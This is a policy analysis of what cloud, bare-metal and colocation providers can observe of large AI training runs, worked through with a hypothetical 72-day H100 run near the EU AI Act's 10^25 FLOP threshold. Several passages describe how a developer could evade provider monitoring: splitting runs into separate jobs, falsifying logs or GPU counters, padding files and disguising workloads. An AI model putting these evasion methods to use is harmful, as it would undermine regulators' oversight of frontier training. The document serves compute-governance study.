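# What providers can see of AI workloads on managed platforms, virtual machines, bare metal and colocation

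## Four ways to rent computing power, and what it means for an operator to see a workload

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks or months. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. They sit in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections. Because a data centre full of GPUs costs so much to build, many AI developers rent instead, and what they rent varies. One developer may hand a finished training program to Amazon or Google and let that company run it. Another may buy its own servers and pay a landlord for floor space and electricity.

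The operator, or provider, is the company the customer contracts with. It always learns something about the customer's work, but what it learns varies, and how much it learns has become a policy question. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments could use "compute providers", the firms that make computing power available for AI, as intermediaries in regulation, much as they already use banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments. The proposal depends on what an operator can find out without reading its customer's code or data, and that depends on which layers of the system the operator runs.

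### The four arrangements

In a managed training service, the customer submits a training job, which consists of a program, the location of the data, and a request for a certain number and kind of machines. The operator starts the machines, runs the program and then stops the machines, so the customer never administers a server.

A GPU virtual machine is a computer defined in software, with GPUs attached. The operator's physical server runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the server's hardware among virtual machines and mediates their access to it. The customer controls the virtual machine's operating system and can install any software on it. Large AI jobs usually have whole servers to themselves, as Heim and colleagues point out, so for these jobs the hypervisor serves mainly to separate the operator from the customer and to let the operator manage security and network settings, rather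 than to share hardware among customers.

With bare metal, the operator leases a whole server to one customer, whose operating system runs directly on the hardware without a hypervisor. The customer is responsible for all the software, while the operator still owns the server and controls the network.

In colocation, the customer also owns the servers. It runs them in someone else's building, where it buys space, power, cooling and network connections.

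| Layer | Managed training service | GPU virtual machine | Bare metal | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Server | Operator owns and runs it | Operator owns and runs it | Operator owns it; one customer has the use of it | Customer owns and runs it |
| Network between servers | Operator | Operator | Operator | Customer, within its own space |
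| Hypervisor or host software | Operator | Operator | None from the operator | Customer, if it wants any |
| Operating system | Operator | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Training code and data | Customer supplies them; operator's systems run them | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Real contracts don't always fit neatly into these cells. For example, a bare-metal provider may be a colocation customer in another company's building. The "operator" in the first row and the "operator" in the second are then different firms.

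The widest gap in the table is between colocation and the other three arrangements, and European law makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's 2024 regulation on data-centre reporting (published on EUR-Lex) separates colocation data centres from co-hosting ones. In a colocation data centre, customers install and manage their own networks, servers and storage, according to the definition reproduced in Verizon's *Data center environmental performance public disclosure* (2026). In a co-hosting data centre, customers run their own services and applications on equipment that the data-centre operator provides (DLA Piper, 2024). By these definitions, managed services, virtual machines and bare metal all appear to be co-hosting.

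Trade associations have relied on this distinction. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked for more time before colocation operators had to report on IT equipment, because they would have to get the data from their tenants, who might regard it as confidential. The industry association eco says of data centres in general that customers and end users determine the workloads, and that the operator has no direct control over how hard the equipment works. Both associations were arguing for lighter duties on their members, but the dependence on tenants does follow from the table, because a colocation operator that runs no servers has no software in them to take readings.

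### Four questions inside one word

Writers on AI oversight speak of an operator's "visibility" into a workload. The word runs together four questions that can have different answers for the same piece of data:

1. Does the signal exist at a point the operator controls?
2. Does the operator record it?
3. May the operator use the record for this purpose?
4. Can the customer alter it?

A working GPU always produces some signal, because it draws power, gives off heat and moves data along cables, but the signal is often somewhere the operator cannot read it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) relays a finding from the research organisation RAND that NVIDIA's H100 chips already contain counters for floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that make up training), memory accesses and traffic between chips. These counters come close to measuring directly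 how much training has taken place. But software ordinarily reads them through the GPU's driver, which runs in the operating system. On a virtual machine or a bare-metal server, the customer controls the operating system, so an operator that owns the chip can still have no ordinary way to read its counters.

What operators record may differ from what they can see, because they keep records for their own purposes, chiefly billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, and reserved machines by the day or month. A customer who reserves GPUs for three months pays for them whether or not it uses them, so the invoice shows the reservation but not what work the GPUs did.

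An operator may also hold records that it does not have permission to use for a new purpose. According to Heim and colleagues, providers collect data for billing, marketing, running and improving the service, catching fraud and abuse, and meeting legal obligations. Estimating the size of a customer's training run for a regulator would be a legal obligation if a law required it, but otherwise it may not fit any of these purposes. Heim and colleagues think providers would have to state any such use clearly in their terms of service, though they expect this to need little change from existing policies. Providers do not open a customer's code or data without permission unless the health of the cluster or the law requires it.

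The fourth question has two versions. The first is whether the customer can falsify the reading, which is possible wherever the customer's own software produces it or the customer typed the data into a form. The second is whether the customer can disguise the work while the reading stays truthful. Heim and colleagues mention unusual number formats, extra traffic to outside networks and deliberately inefficient algorithms as disguises. Each wastes computing time, and they suggest that on a run costing tens of millions of dollars the waste might be enough to deter many customers. They have no measurements to support this conjecture about incentives. Two years later, Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested how well methods for recognising AI training work against customers trying to evade them.

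### What operators were collecting in early 2024

The most useful public source on what it means for an operator to see a workload is still a March 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues. They divide the data an operator might hold into five classes.

Customer information covers names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and times of access. Providers already collect it, and customers can fake much of it. Billing-related technical information is the hardware configuration a customer requested and the number of hours they used it. Providers need this to set up machines and send invoices, and the paper rates it as highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter.

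The next two classes are measurements from the machines. Cluster-level information describes a group of linked servers, such as their power consumption or how much of the network capacity between them is in use. Node-level information comes from inside a single server, such as how busy each accelerator's cores are and how heavily the chip uses its memory. Heim and colleagues report that providers already collect cluster-level data to monitor the health of the service, and that some also collect node-level data. A customer could reshape its workload to make either class of data misleading, though this would probably reduce performance.

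Workload-level information is the code, the data and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training starts, such as how large a correction the model makes at each step. Heim and colleagues list this information as not currently collected, because services are typically designed so that providers cannot retain or inspect it.

The paper's appendix has a more detailed table, with more cautious claims about the two middle classes. It lists power draw and network readings as collected by "some" providers, and accelerator utilisation as hard to collect from bare-metal servers. It describes counting operations by number format, which would come closest to measuring training directly, as an unusual degree of monitoring for an individual customer. Where the two tables differ, the appendix is safer to rely on because it covers each signal separately.

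The evidence for these claims is thin in places. Heim and colleagues drew on conversations, public information and the privacy policies of six companies: Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft. They also interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. A privacy policy is good evidence of what a company reserves the right to collect about its customers, but much weaker evidence of what it logs about a particular GPU. The claims about machine readings therefore rest mainly on the interviews and on research in which Google, Microsoft and Alibaba described how they analyse workloads on their clusters. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. Newer work has not replaced theirs. Ansari's review of April 2026 cites them for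 what billing and metadata records contain, and adds that such records cover only one provider's business and exclude machines that a developer runs on its own premises.

A larger problem is that Heim and colleagues mostly write about compute providers as one group. Their five-class table does not distinguish virtual machines from bare-metal servers, and the difference comes up only in remarks like the one about utilisation in the appendix. Some of the classes clearly vary by product. A colocation provider rents out no GPUs, so it has no invoices for GPU hours. At the other extreme, a managed service can't run a job until the customer hands over part of the job description. Whether information is "already collected" therefore has to be checked for each product.

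### A training run to follow

One hypothetical training run can illustrate all four arrangements. A developer trains a language model continuously for 72 days on 4,096 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, in 512 servers of eight GPUs each. At each step, every GPU processes its share of a batch of text, the servers exchange results over a fast network, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) change slightly. The computing load is steady and traffic between servers is heavy, but little data needs to pass to or from the internet.

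That roughly matches the profile Heim and colleagues expected of frontier training in 2024, except that they expected tens of thousands of accelerators. They proposed an order of that size as the simplest sign that a customer means to train a large model, so an operator that screened only for such orders would miss this run.

The total amount of computation is a product of four numbers:

GPUs × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

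In its H100 datasheet, NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. It notes that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips calculations on weights that are zero, and that the rate without it is half as high. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the right peak is about 989 trillion, and using the listed figure would double the estimate. The number format matters just as much, because the H100's peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, and an operator may not know which format its customer has chosen.

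Utilisation, in this calculation, is the share of the theoretical peak that the chips actually achieve. It stays well below 100 per cent because GPUs spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. (GPU drivers report a percentage under the same name that measures something else, namely the share of time in which the chip was running any program at all. It can stand near 100 while the arithmetic runs at less than half speed.) The example assumes 40 per cent. With 6,220,800 seconds in 72 days, the sum is:

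4,096 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 6,220,800 ≈ 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and so class it as posing systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The company that offers the model then has extra duties, even if another company runs the machines. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the National Law Review reports that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

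The threshold may change. Article 51 provides for the Commission to amend it as technology develops, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the current threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

The example is deliberately just above the threshold, where the outcome depends on utilisation, the number that is hardest for an operator to observe. The run crosses 10²⁵ only if utilisation averages more than about 39.7 per cent. Heim and colleagues use 34 per cent when they estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. (With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, it would need about 38,000, so they seem to have assumed a lower peak or some margin they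 do not explain.) At 34 per cent, the 4,096 GPUs would finish their 72 days at about 8.6 × 10²⁴, under the threshold. The developer would still have used 7.08 million chip-hours (GPUs multiplied by hours), and a provider that bills by the chip-hour would have sent the same invoice. From that invoice, the provider could calculate a ceiling of about 2.5 × 10²⁵, the total at full utilisation. Energy readings might roughly narrow the range.

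## Managed training services: Amazon SageMaker, Google Vertex AI and hosted fine-tuning

The operator of a managed training service can see more than billing information, because the customer must describe the job before the operator starts it. On SageMaker, the machine-learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer describes the job in a request with a fixed set of fields. The request goes to the control plane, the systems AWS uses to receive requests, allocate machines and record those allocations.

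### What the developer has to declare

The reference page for the request, AWS's *CreateTrainingJob*, lists 28 fields and marks only three as required: a name for the job, a storage location for the output, and a role, which is a set of permissions under which SageMaker acts for the customer. A job that runs the customer's own program needs more than that in practice, since SageMaker can't start it without a program and some machines. For the example run, the main entries would be these:

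| Entry | In the example run | What it gives AWS | What the customer can leave vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | Address of a package holding the training program and its supporting software | The package itself, which SageMaker downloads | Its name, and any code the program fetches after it starts |
| Instance type and count | 512 machines of type ml.p5.48xlarge | The model of chip and the number of chips | Nothing |
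| Input data | Up to 20 named sources | Location, file format and compression | Folder names, or the whole entry if the program fetches its own data |
| Hyperparameters | Up to 100 pairs of names and values | Possibly the model's size and the batch size | Everything |
| Time limit | 28 days | The longest the job can run | How long the customer expects it to take |
| Output and checkpoint locations | Storage for the finished model and for copies saved along the way | Where the weights go | Folder names |

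The machine entry is the most dependable, because the developer would get the wrong machines if it entered the wrong type. AWS's *ResourceConfig* lists the machine types a customer can choose, and each name stands for a fixed set of hardware. An ml.p5.48xlarge has eight H100s, so the 4,096 GPUs in the example are 512 of these machines.

The customer writes much of the rest. A developer might name a job "llm-pretrain-140b" and list the number of layers among the hyperparameters, or name it "run-7", leave the hyperparameters empty and put the same settings in a file inside the container. Environment variables (settings that the program reads when it starts) and tags are just as flexible. AWS warns customers not to put secrets in these plain-text fields and holds them "responsible for any potential exposure" if they do, which gives them a reason to write less.

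The container in the request also reveals less about the job than it appears to. SageMaker downloads the whole container, but it will run whatever program the customer has put inside. Containers can reach the internet by default, according to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode*, so a program could download its real training code or data after the job begins, and neither would appear in the request.

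Google's Vertex AI, which Google now documents under its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, requires less information than SageMaker. The customer submits a "custom job", which needs a display name and a job specification, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page. The specification covers the machines, how many to use, and the container or Python package to run. The page lists no separate field in it for training data or hyperparameters, so the customer can handle both inside the program. The example run would leave much the same record of machines on Vertex AI as on SageMaker, but with fewer labels describing the job.

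### One run, three jobs

A SageMaker training job can run for one day by default and 28 days at most, according to AWS's *StoppingCondition*. The 72-day example needs at least three jobs, such as two of 28 days and one of 16, with the second and third each starting from the previous job's last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). For long runs, AWS also sells SageMaker HyperPod, which gives the customer a persistent cluster instead of separate jobs.

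An operator that checked each of the three jobs separately against the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would miss the run, even if it assumed perfect utilisation. In 28 days, 4,096 H100s working at their full 16-bit peak could perform about 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so none of the jobs could reach the threshold alone.

AWS has some ways to link the jobs. If the developer reserved its GPUs through a training plan, AWS's scheme for booking capacity in advance, each request includes the plan's identifier. If the developer keeps its machines in a "warm pool" between jobs, which it can do for up to six hours, the record of the earlier job identifies the job that reused them. Storage locations can also link the jobs, because the second job needs the first job's checkpoint, and the simplest place to get it is the location that the first job declared. A developer who wanted to hide the connection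 could probably avoid leaving any of these traces, with some inconvenience.

### The record as the job runs

AWS's *DescribeTrainingJob* lists the fields that SageMaker returns when a customer looks up a job, so AWS holds at least this information. The fields include most of the original request, the job's start and end times, and the number of billable seconds. Multiplying those seconds by the number of machines gives the computing time. For the first job in the example, 28 days on 512 eight-GPU machines comes to about 2.75 million GPU-hours.

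The record also includes a history of the job's phases, such as starting, downloading data, training and uploading the result. AWS's *SecondaryStatusTransition* shows that each phase has timestamps and can have a message, for instance that a newly launched machine was unhealthy and SageMaker is replacing it. If the job fails, SageMaker adds a reason. A run on 512 servers will probably have hardware faults. The history would show the ones that SageMaker handled, but might not show those that the program recovered from by itself inside the container.

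Readings from the machines go to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI metrics in Amazon CloudWatch* describes readings of processor, GPU, memory and disk use at one-minute intervals. CloudWatch keeps these statistics for 15 months, but finer-resolution readings expire sooner. High, steady GPU use on 512 machines for 72 days would fit a large training run well, but it wouldn't show what share of peak performance the GPUs reached, which the FLOP calculation needs.

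SageMaker Debugger, a profiling tool, provides more detailed readings. AWS says it collects processor, GPU, network and waiting-time data every half second for jobs that a customer starts with SageMaker's Python library. But the customer can turn it off and chooses where its output goes.

The training program's log reveals the most about the work itself. AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Metrics for Monitoring and Analyzing Training Jobs* explains that the program writes values such as its training error to the log, and that SageMaker sends them to CloudWatch in real time. An error that falls slowly for weeks would be strong evidence of training. But the customer's program writes the log and could just as easily write false numbers or none.

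Even the machine readings may depend on the customer, because SageMaker publishes metrics and writes logs under the customer's role, which has to permit both. AWS's *Why can I view the invocation metrics but not the instance metrics* tells customers that they won't see processor and memory readings for endpoints, the part of SageMaker that runs finished models, unless the role has permission to publish them. Training jobs appear to work the same way. Withholding the permission would keep the readings out of the customer's CloudWatch account, but it wouldn't stop AWS from taking its own readings for maintenance on the machines it runs.

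Customers with reserved capacity have recently gained access to machine usage figures, which their invoices lack. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Training Plans now provides capacity utilization monitoring through Amazon CloudWatch* (2026) announces a feature that gives administrators current and past figures for each plan and for the whole account. In the example, if all three jobs drew on the same plan, these figures would put their usage in one place.

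### What isolation, private networks and keys hide

Customers can restrict a managed job in several ways, but most of the restrictions keep out third parties or confine the program itself, and what AWS can see stays much the same.

SageMaker's network isolation stops the container from making network calls, except to the other machines in the same job. SageMaker's own processes run outside the container on those machines, and AWS says they still fetch the data and send logs and metrics. Isolation may even improve the operator's view, because a program without internet access can't download undeclared code or data. Whatever it uses has to arrive in the container or through the listed inputs.

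A private network, which AWS calls a VPC, lets the customer decide what the job may connect to. AWS provides the network, and SageMaker has its own connection to that network for storage and logging. AWS notes that SageMaker also fetches the container image itself. The customer can encrypt traffic between the machines, though this reduces speed somewhat. Encryption would hide the contents of that traffic from someone listening on the network, but not the amount of traffic.

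Encryption keys offer more protection, mainly for stored data. According to AWS's *Key Management*, customers can choose their own keys for the storage that holds inputs and outputs and for the volumes attached to training machines, while AWS manages the key for the operating-system volumes. The exception is machines with built-in drives, where a hardware module in the machine encrypts the drives and the customer can't specify a key. The p5 servers in the example have built-in drives, so the exception covers their working storage. Google Cloud similarly lets customers use their own key on Vertex AI to encrypt all the resources that a job creates.

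Encrypted data still has to be decrypted for the job, since the program needs readable text and usable weights. The developer therefore gives SageMaker permission to decrypt its files while the job runs. If the developer later withdraws the key, any stored copies become unreadable. During the 72 days, though, the key does little to hide the work from SageMaker.

### What software handles and what staff may read

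Nearly all of the access described so far is automated. SageMaker can copy the data, start the container and store the weights without any employee looking at them. Each job requires a role, which authorises SageMaker to "perform tasks on your behalf".

Heim and colleagues found that providers generally stay out of customers' code and data, so an AWS engineer isn't necessarily allowed to open the same files to find out what the developer is training. If the provider's staff don't look inside a job, the reason is probably contracts and internal access controls rather than a technical barrier, since both SageMaker and Vertex AI have an optional feature that lets customers open a command line inside a running job for debugging.

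### Hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer picks an existing model, called the base model, and supplies examples of the behaviour it wants. The provider then adjusts the model's weights with its own training program, rather than running an opaque container supplied by the customer.

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using and adapting ready-made models, customers specify the base model, the type of customisation and the hyperparameters in their request. AWS returns the model's error on a validation set after the job finishes. The customisation types in AWS's *ModelCustomizationJobSummary* include fine-tuning, continued pre-training (further training on general text) and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). SageMaker has a similar "serverless" option, for which AWS can record the base model, the technique, the number of billable tokens (words or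 parts of words) and the job's progress through the data.

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider's program follows the settings the customer declares. A developer who supplies its own container can enter a false hyperparameter and have its program ignore it, but a Bedrock customer who enters the wrong base model will get the wrong model back. The customer still controls the training examples, so the provider can be sure how the model is being trained but much less sure why.

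The operator can also estimate the computation without knowing how heavily the GPUs were used. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per training token for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less if the method leaves most of the parameters frozen. That is less than 1/200,000 of the EU threshold. The operator can see more about jobs of this kind than any other, but they are small, and the developer in the example couldn't use the service because it is training a new model from scratch.

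Even a small fine-tuning job can make a model more willing to produce harmful answers, so providers have reason to watch fine-tuning regardless of how much computation it uses. According to Microsoft's data-privacy documentation for Azure's hosted models, which include OpenAI's, Azure tests each fine-tuned model for potentially harmful responses, but "only the resulting assessment (deployable or not deployable) is logged by the service", not the detailed evidence the test produces about the model's behaviour.

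According to the same documentation, training data stays encrypted in the customer's part of Azure, and OpenAI doesn't receive it. The customer can usually add its own key and can delete the data at any time. Microsoft promises that the data is "NOT used to train any generative AI foundation models without your permission or instruction".

Microsoft's rules on human review apply to prompts and completions, a model's inputs and outputs in use. Automated systems look for signs of abuse and may select a sample for review. Authorised employees can read the text only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They need a manager's approval and a secured workstation, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area they must be located there. Customers can apply for an exemption from human review and the associated storage of their text, although automated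 review may continue. The document sets out no equivalent procedure for staff to review training files uploaded to fine-tune a model, even though they may be able to review suspicious conversations with that model.

### What AWS could tell a regulator about the example run

Suppose a regulator asked AWS whether the three SageMaker jobs had together passed 10²⁵ FLOP. To run the service, AWS has to know which machines it allocated and for how long. It records both, and the customer can't alter either record. The records give the same upper limit as before, about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because that limit is above the threshold, the records alone can't show whether the jobs passed it. AWS would still need a legal basis to use the records for this purpose.

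To estimate the compute used, rather than just its ceiling, AWS would need to know more about the model. If the training log recorded 140 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb would give 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with no need for a utilisation figure. The rule is too rough to establish that a run less than one per cent above the threshold had crossed it, but AWS could tell that the run was close. The log may well be on AWS's systems, because the customer's program wrote it and the customer's role let SageMaker collect it. An employee would need further permission, from the customer or the law, to read it for the regulator.

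An operator might be able to use file sizes instead of the log to estimate the size of a model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 140-billion-parameter model fill 280 gigabytes, and an operator that charges for storage has to measure how much each customer stores. The size of the training data would similarly suggest the number of tokens, but not how many times the program read them. The operator could make these estimates without opening any files, but it would be using storage records for a new purpose, and a developer could thwart it by padding its files or storing them with another company.

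## GPU virtual machines: Amazon EC2 and the limits of the hypervisor's view

A developer who doesn't want a managed service can rent virtual machines from AWS through EC2. For the example run, it would request 512 p5.48xlarge machines, each with eight H100s. It would also choose a region, a location within that region, and a machine image, the copy of an operating system that each machine starts from. Then it would log in, install its training program and start it. AWS receives no job description, because starting a program inside a virtual machine doesn't involve the control plane.

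To supply the machines and charge for them, AWS still has to know which account requested them, the region, the machine type and number, which physical servers they occupy, and when each one started and stopped. Some of this information hints at the workload. Training needs fast connections between servers, so a developer will normally ask AWS to place all 512 machines close together, which someone renting 512 unrelated web servers would have little reason to do. The machine image can also be a clue, since AWS offers images with NVIDIA's driver already installed, but a developer can use its own image instead.

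SageMaker's 28-day limit doesn't apply to virtual machines, so the developer wouldn't have to split the run into three. But EC2 has no record of jobs. Its records would show 4,096 GPUs rented for 72 days. They would look the same if the developer had trained twenty smaller models, served a finished model to the public, or left the machines idle for two weeks while it fixed a bug.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

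In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to identify their largest AI customers and report the high-risk ones. They wanted to define "largest" by total operations, which they thought providers could easily calculate from the chip-hours they bill. They argued that this would not require sacrificing privacy, because providers already know how much computing each customer uses.

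For the example run, the 7.08 million chip-hours billed convert to the ceiling of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would have used 0.76 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.26 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent, so the same bill could come from a run about a quarter below the EU threshold or about a quarter above it.

The bill is more useful for smaller customers. One H100 performs about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its 16-bit peak, so a customer that rented fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours can't have reached 10²⁵ operations in that format, however efficient its program was. With 8-bit numbers, the limit falls to 1.4 million hours. If AWS assumed that large training runs achieve 30 to 50 per cent of peak, it could place a 16-bit run of fewer than 5.6 million hours below the threshold and one of more than 9.4 million above it. The example, at 7.08 million hours, falls in between.

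Egan and Heim mainly wanted a way to pick out customers who deserve a closer look, and chip-hours serve that purpose well. A law could set its threshold in chip-hours to avoid the conversion, but it would then need a separate threshold for each generation of chip and would treat a wasteful developer the same as an efficient one. It would still count every billed hour, including hours when the machines were serving a model or idle, unless the provider could identify those hours.

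### What the host measures by itself

AWS does take some readings without any help from the customer. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* lists those that EC2 sends to CloudWatch, the monitoring service that SageMaker also uses:

| Reading | What EC2 reports | Likely pattern in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Share of physical processor time that goes to running the virtual machine | Fairly steady, since the GPUs do most of the work |
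| Built-in drives | Number of reads and writes, and bytes moved | Depends on where the developer keeps its data |
| Network storage volumes | The same | Bursts, if the program saves its checkpoints there |
| Network | Bytes and packets in and out, over all of the machine's network interfaces | Heavy and constant |
| Status checks | Whether the virtual machine, the underlying system and the attached storage have passed | Occasional failures |
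| GPU power | Share of maximum power, on some machine types only | High for most of the 72 days |

By default, EC2 sends most of these readings every five minutes. If the customer turns on detailed monitoring, EC2 sends them every minute, except for packet counts, which stay at five minutes. Status checks arrive every minute at no charge. As on SageMaker, CloudWatch keeps the statistics for 15 months, so AWS could still look up the whole run a year after it ended. Customers see the data at these intervals, but AWS may well take finer readings for its own maintenance.

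AWS could learn something about the example run from the readings, but it would have to piece the evidence together. Reading the training data takes little bandwidth. Twelve trillion tokens, stored at two to four bytes each, come to between 24 and 48 terabytes. Over 72 days, the whole cluster would need to read only four to eight megabytes a second, which a good home broadband connection could handle. The servers exchange far more data than that with one another.

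Constant heavy traffic, regular bursts of writes to storage and no difference between day and night would suggest training. A service that answers users' questions would usually be busier at some hours than others. EC2's network totals don't separate traffic between the customer's own servers from traffic to the internet, though AWS runs the network and could presumably do so. The totals also omit traffic among the eight GPUs inside a server, which travels over direct links and never reaches a network card.

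Like SageMaker's readings, none of these shows what share of peak performance the GPUs achieved.

### Why the GPU's readings stay with the customer

EC2 can count processor time and network traffic because AWS's own hardware and software handle both for the virtual machine. GPUs usually work differently. In an arrangement called passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a physical GPU to the virtual machine when it starts and restricts that GPU to the virtual machine's own memory. The guest operating system, inside the virtual machine, then loads NVIDIA's driver, which sends work directly to the GPU without involving the hypervisor. The GPU therefore runs almost as fast as in an ordinary server.

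Passthrough also gives the customer access to the GPU's counters. The provider's host can't read them through NVML, NVIDIA's monitoring library, because it has no working driver for a GPU that it has handed over.

In *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*, AWS tells customers who want GPU readings in CloudWatch to use the CloudWatch agent, which runs inside the virtual machine. The customer must add a section to the agent's configuration file and make sure the machine has an NVIDIA driver. The agent gets the readings from nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver, and AWS warns in its troubleshooting advice that the agent may fail to start if it can't find the tool.

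AWS relies on the same agent to find unused GPUs. In June 2025 AWS (2025) announced that Compute Optimizer, its tool for reducing customers' bills, could identify groups of GPU machines left idle after finishing their jobs. The feature requires the customer to enable the agent. AWS probably doesn't routinely have utilisation readings from the host for all its GPU machines, because if it did, it would have little need for the agent here. It could have other reasons for requiring the agent, such as not wanting to use host data for this purpose.

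The last row of the table is an exception because EC2 itself reports GPU power, as a percentage of the maximum, for what AWS calls "a subset of accelerated computing instance types". AWS doesn't name those types or explain how it takes the reading. A virtual-machine provider also has readings from the server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the board that reports power and temperature. AWS could learn from either source that the GPUs were working hard, without relying on the customer's driver.

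Many customers probably install the agent anyway to spot idle GPUs, which are expensive. AWS would then have far more detail about the run, though the customer could stop the agent at any time.

### What nine counters can show

The GPU's counters are useful. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether ordinary NVML readings are enough to tell training from other work. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours international limits on advanced AI, and Tajdari is at the University of Virginia.

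They read nine counters once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor cores and memory, and the traffic to and from the rest of the server. None contains the customer's code, data or weights. Taking the readings didn't measurably slow the GPU. They note that a rival method, which uses a detailed profiling tool, adds 12 to 53 times the original running time.

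The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPU. There were 867 training runs and 352 inference runs (running a finished model). The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle machines. Rahman and Tajdari then trained a classifier that combines the votes of 400 simple decision trees (a random forest) to recognise training runs from about half a minute of readings. They tested it on runs that had not been used to train it, leaving out eight that were too short to use.

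The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training workloads and raised a false alarm on about 3 per cent of everything else. At that rate, if a thousand customers only served models and their work resembled the test set, the provider would wrongly flag about thirty of them. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the provider can demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone, but it would then miss more training.

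Part of the explanation is that training a model on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as just processing it. A model in training first makes a prediction, as it would in ordinary use, and then works backwards through its layers to calculate how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction. The classifier also relies on how readings vary over time, such as how regularly they repeat.

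A provider wouldn't need to retrain the classifier for each new chip. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was right at least 99 per cent of the time. But its accuracy on data-centre GPUs was often below 50 per cent when they trained it on a single consumer card.

The runs were much smaller than the example. They used at most eight GPUs at a time and lasted less than three minutes on average. All 1,404 together used about 117 GPU-hours, compared with 7.08 million for the example. Some split models of up to 70 billion parameters across several GPUs, as large training runs do. A provider watching the example would have 72 days of readings instead of three minutes, which should make the decision easier. But the experiment does not show how GPUs behave when 512 servers have to wait for one another.

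They also tested the effect of deliberate disguise, a test Ansari had found missing from earlier work, and report that it lowers accuracy to between 43 and 87 per cent in the hardest cases.

AWS would learn only whether the GPUs were training, even if the classifier's answer were correct. The nine counters don't include the number of operations performed, and AWS couldn't use the driver's utilisation figure instead. AWS could use the classifier to rule out that the developer had spent the 72 days serving a model. It would then know that the ceiling of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP applied to training, but not how many operations the run had performed.

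### Whether the provider can trust the counters

In one of their two scenarios, Rahman and Tajdari consider a customer that rents GPUs from a cloud provider and tries to hide training from it. They assume that the customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware.

That assumption is correct on EC2 but incomplete. AWS controls the host, the hypervisor and the hardware, but the counters come from a driver inside the guest, where the customer has full administrative control. The customer decides which driver to install, whether to run the agent and what the agent sends. AWS therefore depends on the customer for all nine readings, even though it controls everything on the list.

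As far as the counters are concerned, an EC2 customer is closer to the second scenario, in which a company runs its own hardware and tries to hide training from a regulator. There, Rahman and Tajdari accept that software alone isn't enough, and they say that their result "only holds if the counters themselves are trustworthy". They set out three requirements for the monitoring system:

- It must read the counters by a route that the monitored party can't tamper with, for example through protected GPU firmware.
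- The hardware must sign the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way.
- The monitoring program must be able to prove that nobody has altered it.

An EC2 machine with a standard driver and the CloudWatch agent doesn't meet the first of these, because the agent gets its readings from software the customer administers.

The original assumption fits some other products better. On SageMaker, AWS runs the operating system and the customer supplies only a container, so AWS can take the readings itself. The assumption also fits virtual machines that share a GPU, if the provider keeps a driver on the host to divide the chip between them. But a developer training a large model needs whole GPUs, so it will usually use passthrough machines.

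Most customers have no reason to falsify their GPU readings, so if AWS made the agent a condition of renting 512 GPU servers, it would probably get accurate data from nearly all of them. It could also see at once if the readings stopped. The readings would be good enough for compiling statistics or for finding customers who didn't realise they were near a threshold, but they would be much weaker evidence against a customer who was trying to conceal a run.

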